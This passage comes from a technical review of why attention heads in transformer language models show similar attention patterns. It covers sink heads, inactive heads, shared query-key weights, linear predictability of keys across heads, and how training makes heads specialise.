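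Yang and colleagues' first theorem explains how a sink can keep receiving attention over long distances. If most of the logit comes from a slowly rotating pair of coordinates, distance hardly affects the logit. In one sink head they examined, a single slow pair accounts for about 51 per cent of the contributions to the logit.

Heads that put most of their attention on a sink look alike on most measures, and often do very little. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how many heads a model can lose on a given input because they contribute almost nothing. They used 14 models from the Llama, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and six ways to score a head:

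- the average attention on the first token
- the average entropy of its attention, which is low when a few tokens get most of the weight
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

Each score also has a version divided by the layer's average, making twelve scores in total. For each question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the researchers scored every head, set the output of heads beyond a threshold to zero and recorded the model's answer. On average, they could remove more than 12 per cent of heads and keep accuracy within 1 per cent of the original.

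The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best indicator of inactive heads. It ranked first in 8 of the 14 models and in the top three in 13. Attention to the first token was less reliable and missed more than 7 per cent of inactive heads on average. A head can also be inactive because it spreads its attention over several tokens with short value vectors.

Inactivity and similarity are therefore different properties. Two inactive heads have similar patterns if both attend mostly to the first token, but not if they attend to different tokens with short value vectors. When each score selected about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the two most similar selections had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58.

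The inactive heads can also change from input to input, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues select them again for each one. They describe an earlier test on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of removing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Two sink heads therefore stay alike only if they become active on the same texts, and we can't tell how often that happens from the share of heads removed.

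Fine-tuning seems to matter less than the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that scores had nearly the same distribution in base models and their fine-tuned versions. Model size also made little difference until the models became large.

Inactive heads alone can't account for much of the similarity matrix. Even if the same 12 per cent of heads were inactive on every text and all attended mainly to the first token, pairs of these heads would make up only about 1.4 per cent of all pairs. About 71 per cent of heads would have to be inactive in this way to account for half of all pairs. Attention to the first token affects similarity scores more widely because many active heads also give it part of their attention.

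### Replacing attention with an average

*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) tested how much models depend on attention patterns that adapt to the input. Its method, PAPA, averages a head's attention patterns over many texts and uses this constant pattern for every input. The paper applied PAPA to two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which all read text in both directions. It kept the models frozen and trained only a small classifier on top for each of six tasks.

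Replacing the attention in every head with a constant pattern lowered performance by 8 per cent on average. Replacing it in only half of the heads usually made little difference. Models that performed better to begin with lost more, which suggests that they made better use of attention that adapts to the text.

A relative loss of 8 per cent sounds small, but some of these tasks hardly need attention. The paper also gives results with attention switched off completely, which make a better comparison:

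| Task | Original patterns | Constant patterns | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Constant patterns recover about nine tenths of what attention contributes to recognising names, but only a quarter of what it contributes to MNLI. They do best on tasks where a token's immediate neighbours are especially informative. This fits the patterns themselves, since about 90 per cent of them put most of their attention on the token itself or nearby tokens. About 40 per cent focus on BERT-style special tokens, sometimes in combination with the token itself or nearby tokens.

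Constant patterns averaged over MNLI also worked almost exactly as well on the other five tasks as patterns averaged over each task's own texts. A head's average pattern therefore seems quite stable, so the similarity between two heads' average patterns should be too. This could help explain why Bian and colleagues found such stable matrices in BERT, even on random tokens. The evidence is weaker for current models, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and which handle much longer texts and far more demanding tasks. Even the older models lost more performance when tested on predicting missing words, their original training task.

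### Patterns that move with the text

Fixed patterns can't explain the three heads in layers 18, 22 and 25 of Llama that Peng and colleagues found changing shape together. A head whose logits depend only on distance produces straight diagonals, and a head that attends to a sink produces a vertical line. Neither would change from a staircase on a dialogue to an irregular pattern on code, as these three heads do. Their default rule for sharing patterns also excludes highly sparse heads, which would rule out most heads that attend almost entirely to the previous token or a sink. The heads that share patterns are therefore mainly ones that fixed patterns don't explain.

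Yang and colleagues' theorem on repeating structure comes closest to filling the gap. Suppose a table in a prompt has a new row every 40 tokens, and two heads both have queries and keys that repeat at that interval. If the heads' dominant coordinate pairs also complete a nearly whole number of turns in 40 tokens, both attention patterns will repeat every 40 tokens. In a table with a different row length, both patterns could repeat at that length instead, if the pairs again complete a nearly whole number of turns per row.

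That would be a real case of two heads changing together, but only on text with a regular rhythm. It also assumes that the queries and keys of both heads vary with the text in the same way. Dialogue and novels lack this regular spacing, so heads that change together on them must respond similarly to what the tokens contain.

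## Do heads that change together share the same weights?

If two heads respond in the same way to token content, the simplest explanation is that they have learned similar query-key weights. Two heads in the same layer with identical query-key weights would have identical attention patterns. But separately learned heads never match exactly, so we need to know how much their weights can differ before their patterns differ too.

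### How much the weights can differ

Leave position aside for now, and let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector of token $i$ after the model has rescaled it to a standard length, as most models do before attention. When token $i$ is the one doing the reading, head $h$ gives token $j$ the logit

$$x_i^\top M_h\,x_j$$

where $M_h$ is the head's query-key product $W_QW_K^\top$, divided by $\sqrt d$. The logits of heads $g$ and $h$ therefore differ by $x_i^\top N x_j$, with $N = M_g - M_h$, and

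$$|x_i^\top N x_j|\ \le\ \|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|\,\|N\|$$

Here $\|N\|$ is the largest factor by which $N$ can stretch a vector. If the right-hand side is at most $\delta$ for all tokens, the overlap score of the two heads is at least $1-\tanh(\delta/2)$, the same bound as for heads with similar positional curves.

This bound is very conservative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rescaled vectors have a length of about 64, and $N$ can act on at most 256 directions, 128 from each head. If $N$ stretches all 256 by a factor $s$, the bound allows the logits to differ by up to $4{,}096s$. But if the tokens' vectors pointed in every direction equally often, the typical difference would be only $16s$.

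More importantly, the vectors don't point in every direction equally often. If $P$ projects onto the directions they do take, the difference between the two heads' logits is $x_i^\top PNP\,x_j$. When $PNP = 0$, the two heads have the same attention pattern on every text whose vectors stay within those directions, even if their weights differ in other directions.

Suppose that in the example about Aunt Sally, one coordinate of the residual stream marks names and another marks the names of aunts and uncles. Head A reads the first and head B reads the second. In texts where every name belongs to an aunt or uncle, the two coordinates are always equal, so no vector has a component in the direction that separates the heads. The sentence about Tom contains a vector that does. Shared query-key structure and features that occur together are therefore less distinct than they first seemed. Heads with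 shared query-key structure agree in every direction, while heads whose features occur together agree in the directions found in ordinary text.

The weights can also differ in a way that never shows, because the softmax ignores any amount added to a whole row of logits. Write each token's vector as $x_j = \mu + z_j$, where $\mu$ is the average vector. Then

$$x_i^\top N x_j = x_i^\top N\mu + x_i^\top N z_j$$

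and the first term is the same for every $j$. On the key side, the heads only need to agree about how tokens differ from the average.

### Why the query matrix alone misleads

To compare two heads' weights, a researcher might start with their query matrices. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, explain why this can go wrong. Suppose the second head has the queries and keys of the first, all rotated by the same matrix $R$. The rotation cancels in the product:

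$$W_QR\,(W_KR)^\top = W_QRR^\top W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top$$

The two heads have identical patterns, but the entries of their query matrices may look unrelated. (Cordonnier and colleagues add that the columns of the two query matrices can span orthogonal spaces. This isn't right, since a rotation of this kind mixes the columns without changing the space they span. Measures that compare only these spaces, such as the one that Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) propose in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, are unaffected by it.)

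This freedom is small. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates that a fraction $1/(2H)$ of the attention parameters in a layer with $H$ heads has no effect of its own, or 1.6 per cent with 32 heads. This count includes the similar freedom between value and output matrices. This freedom is still enough to make two perfectly matching heads look different to anyone who compares their matrices entry by entry.

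RoPE removes most of this freedom, because it inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices:

$$x_i^\top W_Q\,R_{i-j}\,W_K^\top x_j$$

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that a change to the query and key matrices now generally leaves attention unchanged only if it rotates and rescales each pair of coordinates separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, such a change has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

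It also means that two heads with the same query-key product can compute different logits under RoPE. To compute the same logits, they have to agree at every distance between tokens, not only at distance 0. For example, one head could have a single pair of coordinates, which RoPE turns by 90° per token, and a second head could have the same two coordinates swapped in both its queries and its keys. Their query-key products are identical, but if the first head's query is (1, 0) and its key for the previous token is (0, 1), one head gives that token a logit of 1 and the other gives it −1.

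For the same reason, a component that all keys share no longer cancels. Cordonnier and colleagues show that in a model like BERT, the bias added to every key has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row. With RoPE, that amount depends on the distance between the query and the key, so the large key biases in Qwen can help produce a slash pattern.

Comparing matrices entry by entry can miss a match but is unlikely to produce a false one, because two heads with nearly the same query and key matrices also have nearly the same logits for the same inputs. This lends credibility to Cao and colleagues' finding that, in Llama2-7B, the pairs of heads with the most similar weights match those with the most similar patterns. Their finding remains the most direct evidence that heads with similar patterns have similar weights.

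### Heads in different layers

A head in a later layer reads a different vector, $x_i + u_i$, where $u_i$ is the change since the earlier layer. If all the vectors have length $r$ and no change is longer than $\|u\|$, the logits can differ by up to

$$r^2\|N\| + 2r\,\|u\|\,\|M_g\|$$

where $g$ is the later head. Similar weights guarantee similar patterns only if the second term is small too, so the residual stream has to change slowly.

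*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the vectors at neighbouring layers of Llama and Qwen models have very high cosine similarity, often close to 1. But even a cosine similarity of 0.99 allows $\|u\|$ to be 0.14 of $r$, and the second term can then reach 28 per cent of the largest logit the head could give any token.

The same paper attributes the high similarity to the vectors pointing in similar directions for all tokens. Suppose a component common to all tokens makes up 95 per cent of each vector's squared length. A later layer could replace the rest of each vector, which is specific to the token, with something unrelated, and the cosine similarity would still be 0.95. Because the common component is the same for every token, it can't make a head favour one token over another based on content. The token-specific part can, and it may change much faster than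 the cosine similarity suggests.

Accumulation also makes layers look alike. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, consider a simple case in which every layer adds something unrelated to what earlier layers added. If all the additions have the same size, the totals after 18 and 25 layers have a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{18/25}$, or 0.85, because the later total contains the earlier one. Layers are more alike than this in 15 of the 16 models they measured, including Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the extra similarity comes from correlations between different layers' additions. But their measure uses one averaged vector per passage, so it doesn't show how individual tokens change.

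The differences add up across many layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) finds that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, an ordinary token's vector at the last layer has little in common with its vector just after the sink appears. The sink token's vector hardly changes over the same layers, which may help heads in distant layers use the same sink.

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, show that the relations between vectors also change across layers. For each of 2,048 web texts, they found the ten others with the most similar vectors at a given layer. In their main example, a text's ten neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B included none of its ten neighbours at layer 30. They compared different texts by their last tokens, whereas attention compares tokens within a text. Still, a head that matches tokens by their overall similarity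 would probably behave differently at the two depths.

Peng and colleagues' three heads, in layers 18, 22 and 25, are closer together than that. But similar weights alone would not guarantee that their patterns match. The heads would also have to read a part of the residual stream that stays nearly constant from layer 18 to layer 25. Peng and colleagues base their case on the heads' patterns, not their weights, so we don't know whether these heads meet either condition.

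### Shared dimensions in BERT

Cordonnier and colleagues also looked for common structure in the weights of BERT-base, where each layer has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each. The query-key product of a single head typically uses most of its 64 dimensions. But when they joined the heads' matrices and multiplied them, a third of the layer's 768 dimensions held almost all the energy (squared size) of the product. Heads that used entirely separate dimensions would need all 768. They conclude that the heads focus on the same subspaces.

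The conclusion is plausible, but this measurement doesn't establish it. The joined product is the sum of the heads' separate products. If four heads had much larger weights than the other eight, their 4 × 64 = 256 dimensions, a third of the total, would hold almost all the energy even if no two heads shared anything.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They designed an attention layer in which all heads use one common set of query and key dimensions, and each head has only its own list of weights $m_h$ for combining them:

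$$x_i^\top \tilde W_Q\,\mathrm{diag}(m_h)\,\tilde W_K^\top x_j$$

With this design, the query and key matrices could be a quarter of their usual size without loss of accuracy, so giving every head its own dimensions seems largely unnecessary.

But heads can share dimensions and still have different attention patterns. Heads A and B would fit this design if they shared two dimensions, one for names and one for the names of aunts and uncles, with head A weighting them (3, 0) and head B (0, 3). They would then have all their query and key dimensions in common but still score Tom differently.

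### Predicting one head's keys from another's

Shaikh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models*, looked for shared structure in the vectors that heads compute on real text. They ran 150 sequences of web text from C4 through several models and recorded every head's queries, keys and values for about 30,000 tokens. They then fitted the best linear map from each reference head's vectors to those of each target head in the same layer or a later one. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the map explains.

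In Llama-3.1-8B, they report that 75 per cent of pairs have an $R^2$ above 0.5 for keys, with a median of 0.57. Predictions improve with more reference heads. The mean $R^2$ is 0.71 with the best three and 0.76 with the best five. With five, more than three quarters of heads exceed 0.72. Each layer of this model has only eight sets of keys, so five references from the same layer would be most of the other seven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the median $R^2$ with five references is about 0.85.

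The figures for single pairs are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, only about half of the pairs exceed 0.5, and an appendix gives means between 0.25 and 0.29. If 75 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.5, the mean would be at least 0.375. The highest figures may be for each head's best partner rather than for all pairs, in which case the typical pair is much less predictable than the headline result suggests.

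The appendix also shows that the distance between layers matters little. The mean $R^2$ is 0.29 for heads at most two layers apart and 0.26 for heads further apart. Since the residual stream carries information forward, the heads' inputs explain this more easily than a special relation between the weights of neighbouring heads.

Almost none of this predictability exists before training. With random weights, the average $R^2$ between two heads' keys in Llama-3.1-8B is below 0.05, and fewer than 5 per cent of pairs exceed 0.10. To see how it develops, Shaikh and colleagues used saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of training, up to about 4 trillion tokens.

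At the start of training, nearly every head's best predictor is in another layer. By 50,000 to 100,000 steps, most of the best predictors are in the same layer. The early pattern means little, because all predictions are poor at that point. Which one is best is mostly luck, and most candidates are in other layers. With 32 layers of 32 heads, only about one head in eight would have its best predictor in its own layer by chance. The later share is far higher, so training creates strong relations within layers.

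They also tracked the weights themselves, using what they call the overlap dimension. If $W_{K,1},\dots,W_{K,H}$ are the key matrices of a layer's heads and $W_K$ joins them side by side, it is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{rank}(W_{K,h})-\mathrm{rank}(W_K)$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, so the result counts the directions the heads share. After 100 training steps, the count is below 5 for queries, keys and values. It then rises steeply for keys, more gently for queries, and hardly at all for values. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that heads become predictable because training aligns their weights, most of all their key weights.

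### What a theorem about random weights leaves out

They support this reading with a theorem. Let $A$ and $B$ be the key matrices of two heads, each with $m$ rows and $k$ columns of independent random numbers, where $k$ is at most half of $m$. Let the input $x$ also be random, with the same variance in every direction. Then, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, even the best linear map $C$ leaves an error of

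$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x^\top AC-x^\top B\|^2\ \ge\ \tfrac12 k(m-k)$$

The proof has three steps. Because the input varies equally in all directions, the expected error is just the squared size of $AC-B$. The best choice of $C$ removes the part of $B$ that lies in the $k$ directions spanned by $A$, and nothing else. Since $B$ is random, each of its columns has on average only $k/m$ of its squared length in those directions, and a standard inequality shows that large deviations from this average are very unlikely. (The paper also gives the bound as $\tfrac12 mk$, which is slightly too high. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion.)

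The expected $R^2$ is therefore about $k/m$. For Llama-3.1-8B, with $k = 128$ and $m = 4{,}096$, this is 0.03, close to the value measured before training.

However, training changes two things at once. It changes the weights, and it changes the vectors that the heads read. If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, the error becomes $\|\Sigma^{1/2}(AC-B)\|^2$ in squared size, so mismatches count only in directions where the inputs vary. Suppose the inputs vary equally in $r$ directions and not at all in the others. With random weights and $n$ reference heads, $R^2$ is then about $nk/r$, up to a maximum of 1:

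| Directions in which inputs vary | $R^2$ with one reference | $R^2$ with five references |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 800 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Random key matrices could therefore produce values like those in a trained model if the inputs vary in only several hundred directions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) suggests that this number is realistic. In a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions, what a single layer adds to the residual stream lies mostly in a subspace of about 500 to 800 dimensions. The table is still only a rough guide, because the stream sums the contributions of many layers and may use more dimensions, and because real inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

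Values also become predictable from other heads, although the overlap dimension of their weights barely rises. Correlated inputs therefore probably explain much of the predictability. The low overlap is strong evidence for this but not quite proof, because an overlap dimension of 0 means only that the heads' directions are independent. Two lines at an angle of one degree have an overlap dimension of 0, yet each predicts the other almost perfectly. Shaikh and colleagues describe the value subspaces as nearly orthogonal, which doesn't follow from the overlap dimension.

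Work on merging heads also suggests that inputs matter. When engineers convert a model with separate keys for each head into one where groups of heads share keys and values, they have to decide which heads to group. *Optimised Grouped-Query Attention Mechanism for Transformers* (2024) found that similarity between the heads' outputs on text was a better guide than similarity between their weights. Hidden rotations could explain part of this difference, though. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) therefore aligns heads before grouping them by the similarity of their keys or values.

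Shaikh and colleagues compare a fully trained model with a fully random one, which doesn't separate the two explanations for keys. A simple control would be to pass a trained model's residual stream through random key matrices and measure $R^2$ again. The inputs would explain most of the effect if the result were close to 0.76 with five references, and the trained weights would if it stayed near 0.16.

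### Do the same relations hold on other kinds of text?

If one head's key matrix is an exact linear function of another's, their keys are related in the same way on every input, whereas a relation that comes from correlated inputs holds only as long as those correlations do. Testing linear maps between keys on new kinds of text can therefore help show which kind of relation two heads have. Shaikh and colleagues ran such tests as part of a method for saving memory.

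While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Their method stores them for only half of the heads and reconstructs the rest with linear maps. It first measures how well each head predicts each of the others, then chooses heads to reconstruct that several stored heads predict well. This halves the memory for keys and values but lowers average accuracy on five benchmarks, from 63.6 to 58.1 per cent for Qwen3-32B, from 58.5 to 54.0 for Falcon3-10B and from 55.7 to 45.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Evidently, a reconstruction with a seemingly high $R^2$ can still lose a good deal of information that the model needs.

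For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the maps were fitted on mathematics, code or psychology questions and used to reconstruct keys, values or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy on six mathematics tests and on HumanEval, a programming test. Without reconstruction, the model scores 36.6 on mathematics and 58.4 on HumanEval.

| Maps fitted on | Mathematics: keys | Values | Both | HumanEval: keys | Values | Both |
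|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34.8 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 51.8 | 42.7 | 20.1 |
| Code | 34.9 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 39.6 |
| Psychology | 33.8 | 31.5 | 27.2 | 46.3 | 35.4 | 12.8 |

(One table in the paper labels the mathematics averages as GSM8K results. GSM8K is only one of the six tests, and the model scores 75.35 on it without reconstruction. The paper also gives the average without reconstruction as 36.77, but the six scores average 36.64.)

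The choice of texts used to fit the maps hardly matters for keys. Maps fitted on mathematics even do better on HumanEval than maps fitted on code, though the test has only 164 problems and the gap is about ten of them. The choice matters much more for values, where maps fitted on code score 49.4 on HumanEval and maps fitted on psychology score 35.4.

We would expect this if the relations between keys come partly from the weights and the relations between values come mostly from correlated inputs. The growth of the overlap dimension also fits this explanation. But accuracy is an indirect measure of how well a map fits, because an error in a key passes through the softmax, which may reduce its effect, while an error in a value goes directly into the head's output. $R^2$ on each kind of text, using maps fitted on a different kind, would be better evidence.

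The transfer of keys is the paper's most encouraging result for stable similarity, because it means some relations between heads carry over from mathematics to code and psychology without adjustment. However, these relations are between the heads' keys, not their attention patterns.

### Heads with the same keys and different patterns

Two heads can attend to different tokens even when a linear map turns one head's keys into the other's. Suppose both heads have the query (2, 0), and three tokens have the keys (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, 0) in the first head. In the second head, every key has the opposite sign. Each head's keys then predict the other's perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. Without the division by $\sqrt d$, the first head gives the three tokens attention weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The second head gives them the same weights in reverse order, so the overlap between the heads is only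 0.15.

Heads in the same key-value group share key weights. As *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, changing these weights alters the patterns of all the heads in the group, but differently for each head because their queries differ.

Heads in a group may nevertheless have similar patterns if their keys vary in few directions. In the extreme case, the keys differ from one another along a single direction $e$, so that $k_j = \bar k + t_j e$. A head with query $q$ then gives token $j$ the logit

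$$q\cdot\bar k + t_j\,(q\cdot e)$$

The first term is the same for every token, so it cancels out. All heads with a positive $q\cdot e$ therefore rank the tokens in the same order and differ only in how sharply they concentrate their weight on the top ones. For three tokens with $t_j$ equal to 2, 1 and 0, a head with $q\cdot e = 1$ has weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a head with $q\cdot e = 3$ has weights of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. A head with a negative $q\cdot e$ reverses the order.

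Real keys are more complex, but they still vary mainly in a limited number of directions. *Loki* (2024) found this in every model and dataset it tested, both before and after RoPE rotates the keys. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a few directions account for most of the variance of each head's keys. This leaves heads that share keys with fewer ways to differ.

This may be why *VSPrefill* found such consistent patterns within key-value groups. The paper gives no similarity score, but its method tests the idea in practice. A small network uses a group's keys and values, without any queries, to predict which tokens and distances matter. All the heads in the group then use the same selection. Across two long-text benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct keep on average 98.35 per cent of their full-attention accuracy. The shared keys and values must therefore contain much of the information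 about where the group will attend, although a selection can be large enough to cover heads with rather different patterns.

Shared keys could also explain why *ProxyAttn* needed four representative heads for a Qwen model but only one for a Llama model. The paper tentatively links this difference to the Qwen model's seven heads per set of keys. Qwen2.5-7B has that ratio and four sets of keys in each layer, so each representative could correspond to one set. But the single representative in Llama stands for heads that use several sets of keys, so in that model at least, heads can select the same blocks of text without sharing keys.

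Pairs in the same group are too rare to explain much of the similarity matrix directly, but they show that heads with identical key weights can still have different patterns.

### Head types in frozen weights

You can still learn a good deal about how a head behaves from its weights alone. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) sorts heads into retrieval heads and streaming heads without running the model on any text. Streaming heads attend mainly to the first tokens and the most recent ones.

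Their method uses the singular values of $M_h$, which measure how strongly the head responds to each of its matching directions. They divide these values by their sum to get shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and compute

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big)$$

This is the effective rank, which is 1 if a single direction dominates and 128 if 128 directions matter equally. Heads with low effective rank count as retrieval heads, and the rest as streaming heads. In models with shared keys, all the heads in a group get the same label, based on their average.

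To test the labels, they let half of the heads attend to the whole text and limited the others to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. They scored the models on the long-document tests in LongBench.

| Heads with full attention | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 39.10 | 48.65 |
| Half with the lowest effective rank | 38.78 | 47.55 |
| Random half | 29.53 | 30.89 |
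| Half with the highest effective rank | 21.45 | 23.31 |

The comparisons with random and reversed selections show that the weights contain information about which heads need distant text. Including RoPE's rotations changes the ranking little, with a correlation above 0.98 between the two versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the pattern of average attention distances across heads is also much the same for texts of 4,000 and 100,000 tokens.

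It is less clear why effective rank works. Yang, Shang and colleagues argue that a few dominant directions let a head search for specific content. If so, stable rank should work too, because it also falls when a few directions dominate. But it scores 32.46 on Llama, barely better than a random half.

These types can explain some similarity between heads. Two streaming heads both put much of their attention on the first and most recent tokens, so they will look alike on any text. If half of the heads are streaming heads, pairs of them make up about a quarter of all pairs. But the singular values don't show which tokens a head attends to. A head that matches pronouns to names and one that matches closing brackets to opening brackets could have the same singular values and never attend to the same token. Retrieval heads are the most likely to change with the text, but we can't predict from their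 type which of them will change together.

### A test on the whole similarity matrix

No one has yet tested whether similar weights predict the whole similarity matrix on new texts. Cao and colleagues compared weights with attention patterns only for the most similar pairs of heads. Shaikh and colleagues instead predict keys, and Yang, Shang and colleagues predict a head's type.

The bilinear form of the logit suggests how to do it. Let $C$ be the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the tokens of some sample of texts, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the same vectors. If we treat the reading token and the token it reads from as unrelated, the expected squared difference between the logits of two heads in one layer, apart from amounts that are constant along a row, is

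$$\mathrm{tr}\big(C\,N\,\Sigma\,N^\top\big)$$

With RoPE, $N$ depends on the distance between the tokens, so the calculation has to average over distances. For heads in different layers, it also needs the covariances between those layers.

A researcher could calculate this for every pair of heads using Wikipedia text, then check how well it predicts which heads have similar patterns on code, dialogue and random tokens. A second prediction would replace $C$ and $\Sigma$ with identity matrices, so it would depend only on the weights. If the second prediction did about as well as the first on every kind of text, the heads would be alike because of their weights. If the first did much better on ordinary text but lost its advantage on random tokens, the similarity would depend on the directions found in ordinary text. For heads A and B, the first prediction would hold on stories about aunts and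 fail on stories about Tom.

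## How does training produce groups of similar heads?

Before training, one head's keys are almost useless for predicting another's, as Shaikh and colleagues found. Training must therefore create most of the structure that makes heads alike, and it starts from heads with no assigned roles. If we swap two heads in a layer along with all their weights, the model computes exactly the same function, because the layer simply adds up their outputs. (In models with shared keys, this works within a key-value group or for whole groups.)

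If two heads in a layer started with identical weights, they would stay identical, because they read the same vectors and receive the same error signal, so each training step would change both in the same way. The random order of the training texts would not separate them, because both heads get the same texts. In practice, each head starts with its own random weights, and heads specialise only if these small differences grow. Heads whose differences never grow enough would remain a group.

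### How two heads end up on the same token

Take a layer with two heads, F and G, that has to produce two numbers. One is 3 times the content $x_1$ of the previous token, and the other is the content $x_2$ of the token before that. The contents vary independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. Head $h$ gives a share $a_h$ of its attention to the previous token and the rest to the other one, and its output weights $(u_h, w_h)$ determine what it adds to each number:

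$$\sum_h (u_h, w_h)\,\big(a_h x_1+(1-a_h)x_2\big)$$

The error in the table is half the expected squared difference from the correct numbers.

| Stage | F's attention to the previous token | F's output weights | G's attention to the previous token | G's output weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| Together | 1 | (1.5, 0) | 1 | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Partly separated | 1 | (3, −1) | 0.5 | (0, 2) | 0 |
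| Fully separated | 1 | (3, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |

At the start of training, both heads' output weights grow in the ratio 3 to 1, because getting the first number right reduces the error most. Training then pulls each head's attention towards the previous token nine times as strongly as towards the other token, since the factor of 3 counts once in the output weights and again in the error. Both heads therefore come to attend to the previous token.

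Two identical heads can't reduce the error below 0.5, because together they are equivalent to one head with twice the output, and a single attention pattern can't separate the two contents. But if G starts out attending slightly more to the other token, it can begin to supply the missing number, and the small difference between the heads grows.

The two heads don't have to separate fully, though. When G still gives half its attention to the previous token, F can subtract the unwanted part, which brings the error to 0. Their attention then overlaps by 0.5, and nothing in this example separates them further.

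### Heads that leave a shared pattern one at a time

The example is a small case of a model that Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) present in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. They also tested the idea on small transformers, training a one-layer network with three heads on artificial sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve. These twelve positions form three groups of four, and each group has 1.7 times as much influence as the next.

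After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each attended to a different group. The same stages appeared when the most influential positions were the furthest away, and in models with two layers. In a simplified version whose heads started out identical, the model learned the most influential pattern and then stopped improving.

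For a simplified version of the task, Yüksel and colleagues prove that identical heads all converge on the most important position and share the work equally. Real heads start out slightly different. If the initial difference is at most $\varepsilon$, then at time $t$ it is at most

$$\varepsilon e^{ct}\qquad\text{for } t\le\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2c}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the task. At the end of this period, the bound is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so heads that start within 0.0001 of each other are still within 0.01. Starting closer together keeps heads alike for longer, but only logarithmically.

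They also prove that once a head begins to shift its attention away from the shared position, it will learn to attend to the next most important position and stop attending to the shared one altogether. This result requires the head to give at least a little attention to some third position, which the example above doesn't have. That stray attention does less damage when more of the head's remaining attention goes to the useful token, which favours full separation. The proof assumes that the other heads adjust almost instantly and that the head doesn't return to the shared position. The theory therefore covers each stage separately, while simulations support the transitions between stages.

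Heads that have not yet moved to another pattern stay together on the first one. The proofs assume as many useful patterns as heads, so every head ends up with its own. If there were more heads than useful patterns, the extra heads would presumably stay on the first pattern as a group. Too little data can also stop this process early. When trained on only 600 sequences, the model gave very little attention to the least influential group of positions.

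This task can only produce groups of positional heads, because the useful tokens are always the same distance back. It doesn't explain how heads could stay similar while their attention patterns change.

### Heads that find the same token wherever it is

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model in which attention depends on content. Each input is a list of random vectors, one of which, at a random position, also contains a signal made up of a few hidden directions. The layer has to return that vector. Each head has a single learned vector $k_h$, and its logit for a token is the dot product of $k_h$ and the token's vector.

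Two heads with the same $k_h$ have identical patterns on every input, although the patterns move with the signal. This is a simple version of the similarity that Peng and colleagues observed. Training produces it without any special mechanism, because all heads first align with the average signal and only later with directions that distinguish the heads.

The delay comes from the same exponential growth as before. In $D$ dimensions, a random starting vector typically has an alignment of about $1/\sqrt D$ with any given direction. For $D = 10{,}000$ this is 0.01, so the alignment must grow about a hundredfold before it matters. In a simulation of this size, the heads began to learn the common direction at about time 1 and separated at about time 10.

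The heads remain partly similar even after they separate because, with the ordinary softmax, each learns a combination of all the directions rather than a single one. The signs differ between heads, so one might learn $e_1+e_2+e_3$ and another $e_1+e_2-e_3$. These two heads would give the same logit to a token whose signal lies along $e_1$ or $e_2$, and opposite logits to one whose signal lies along $e_3$. They would look like duplicates on any set of texts in which $e_3$ is rare, much as heads A and B do on stories about aunts.

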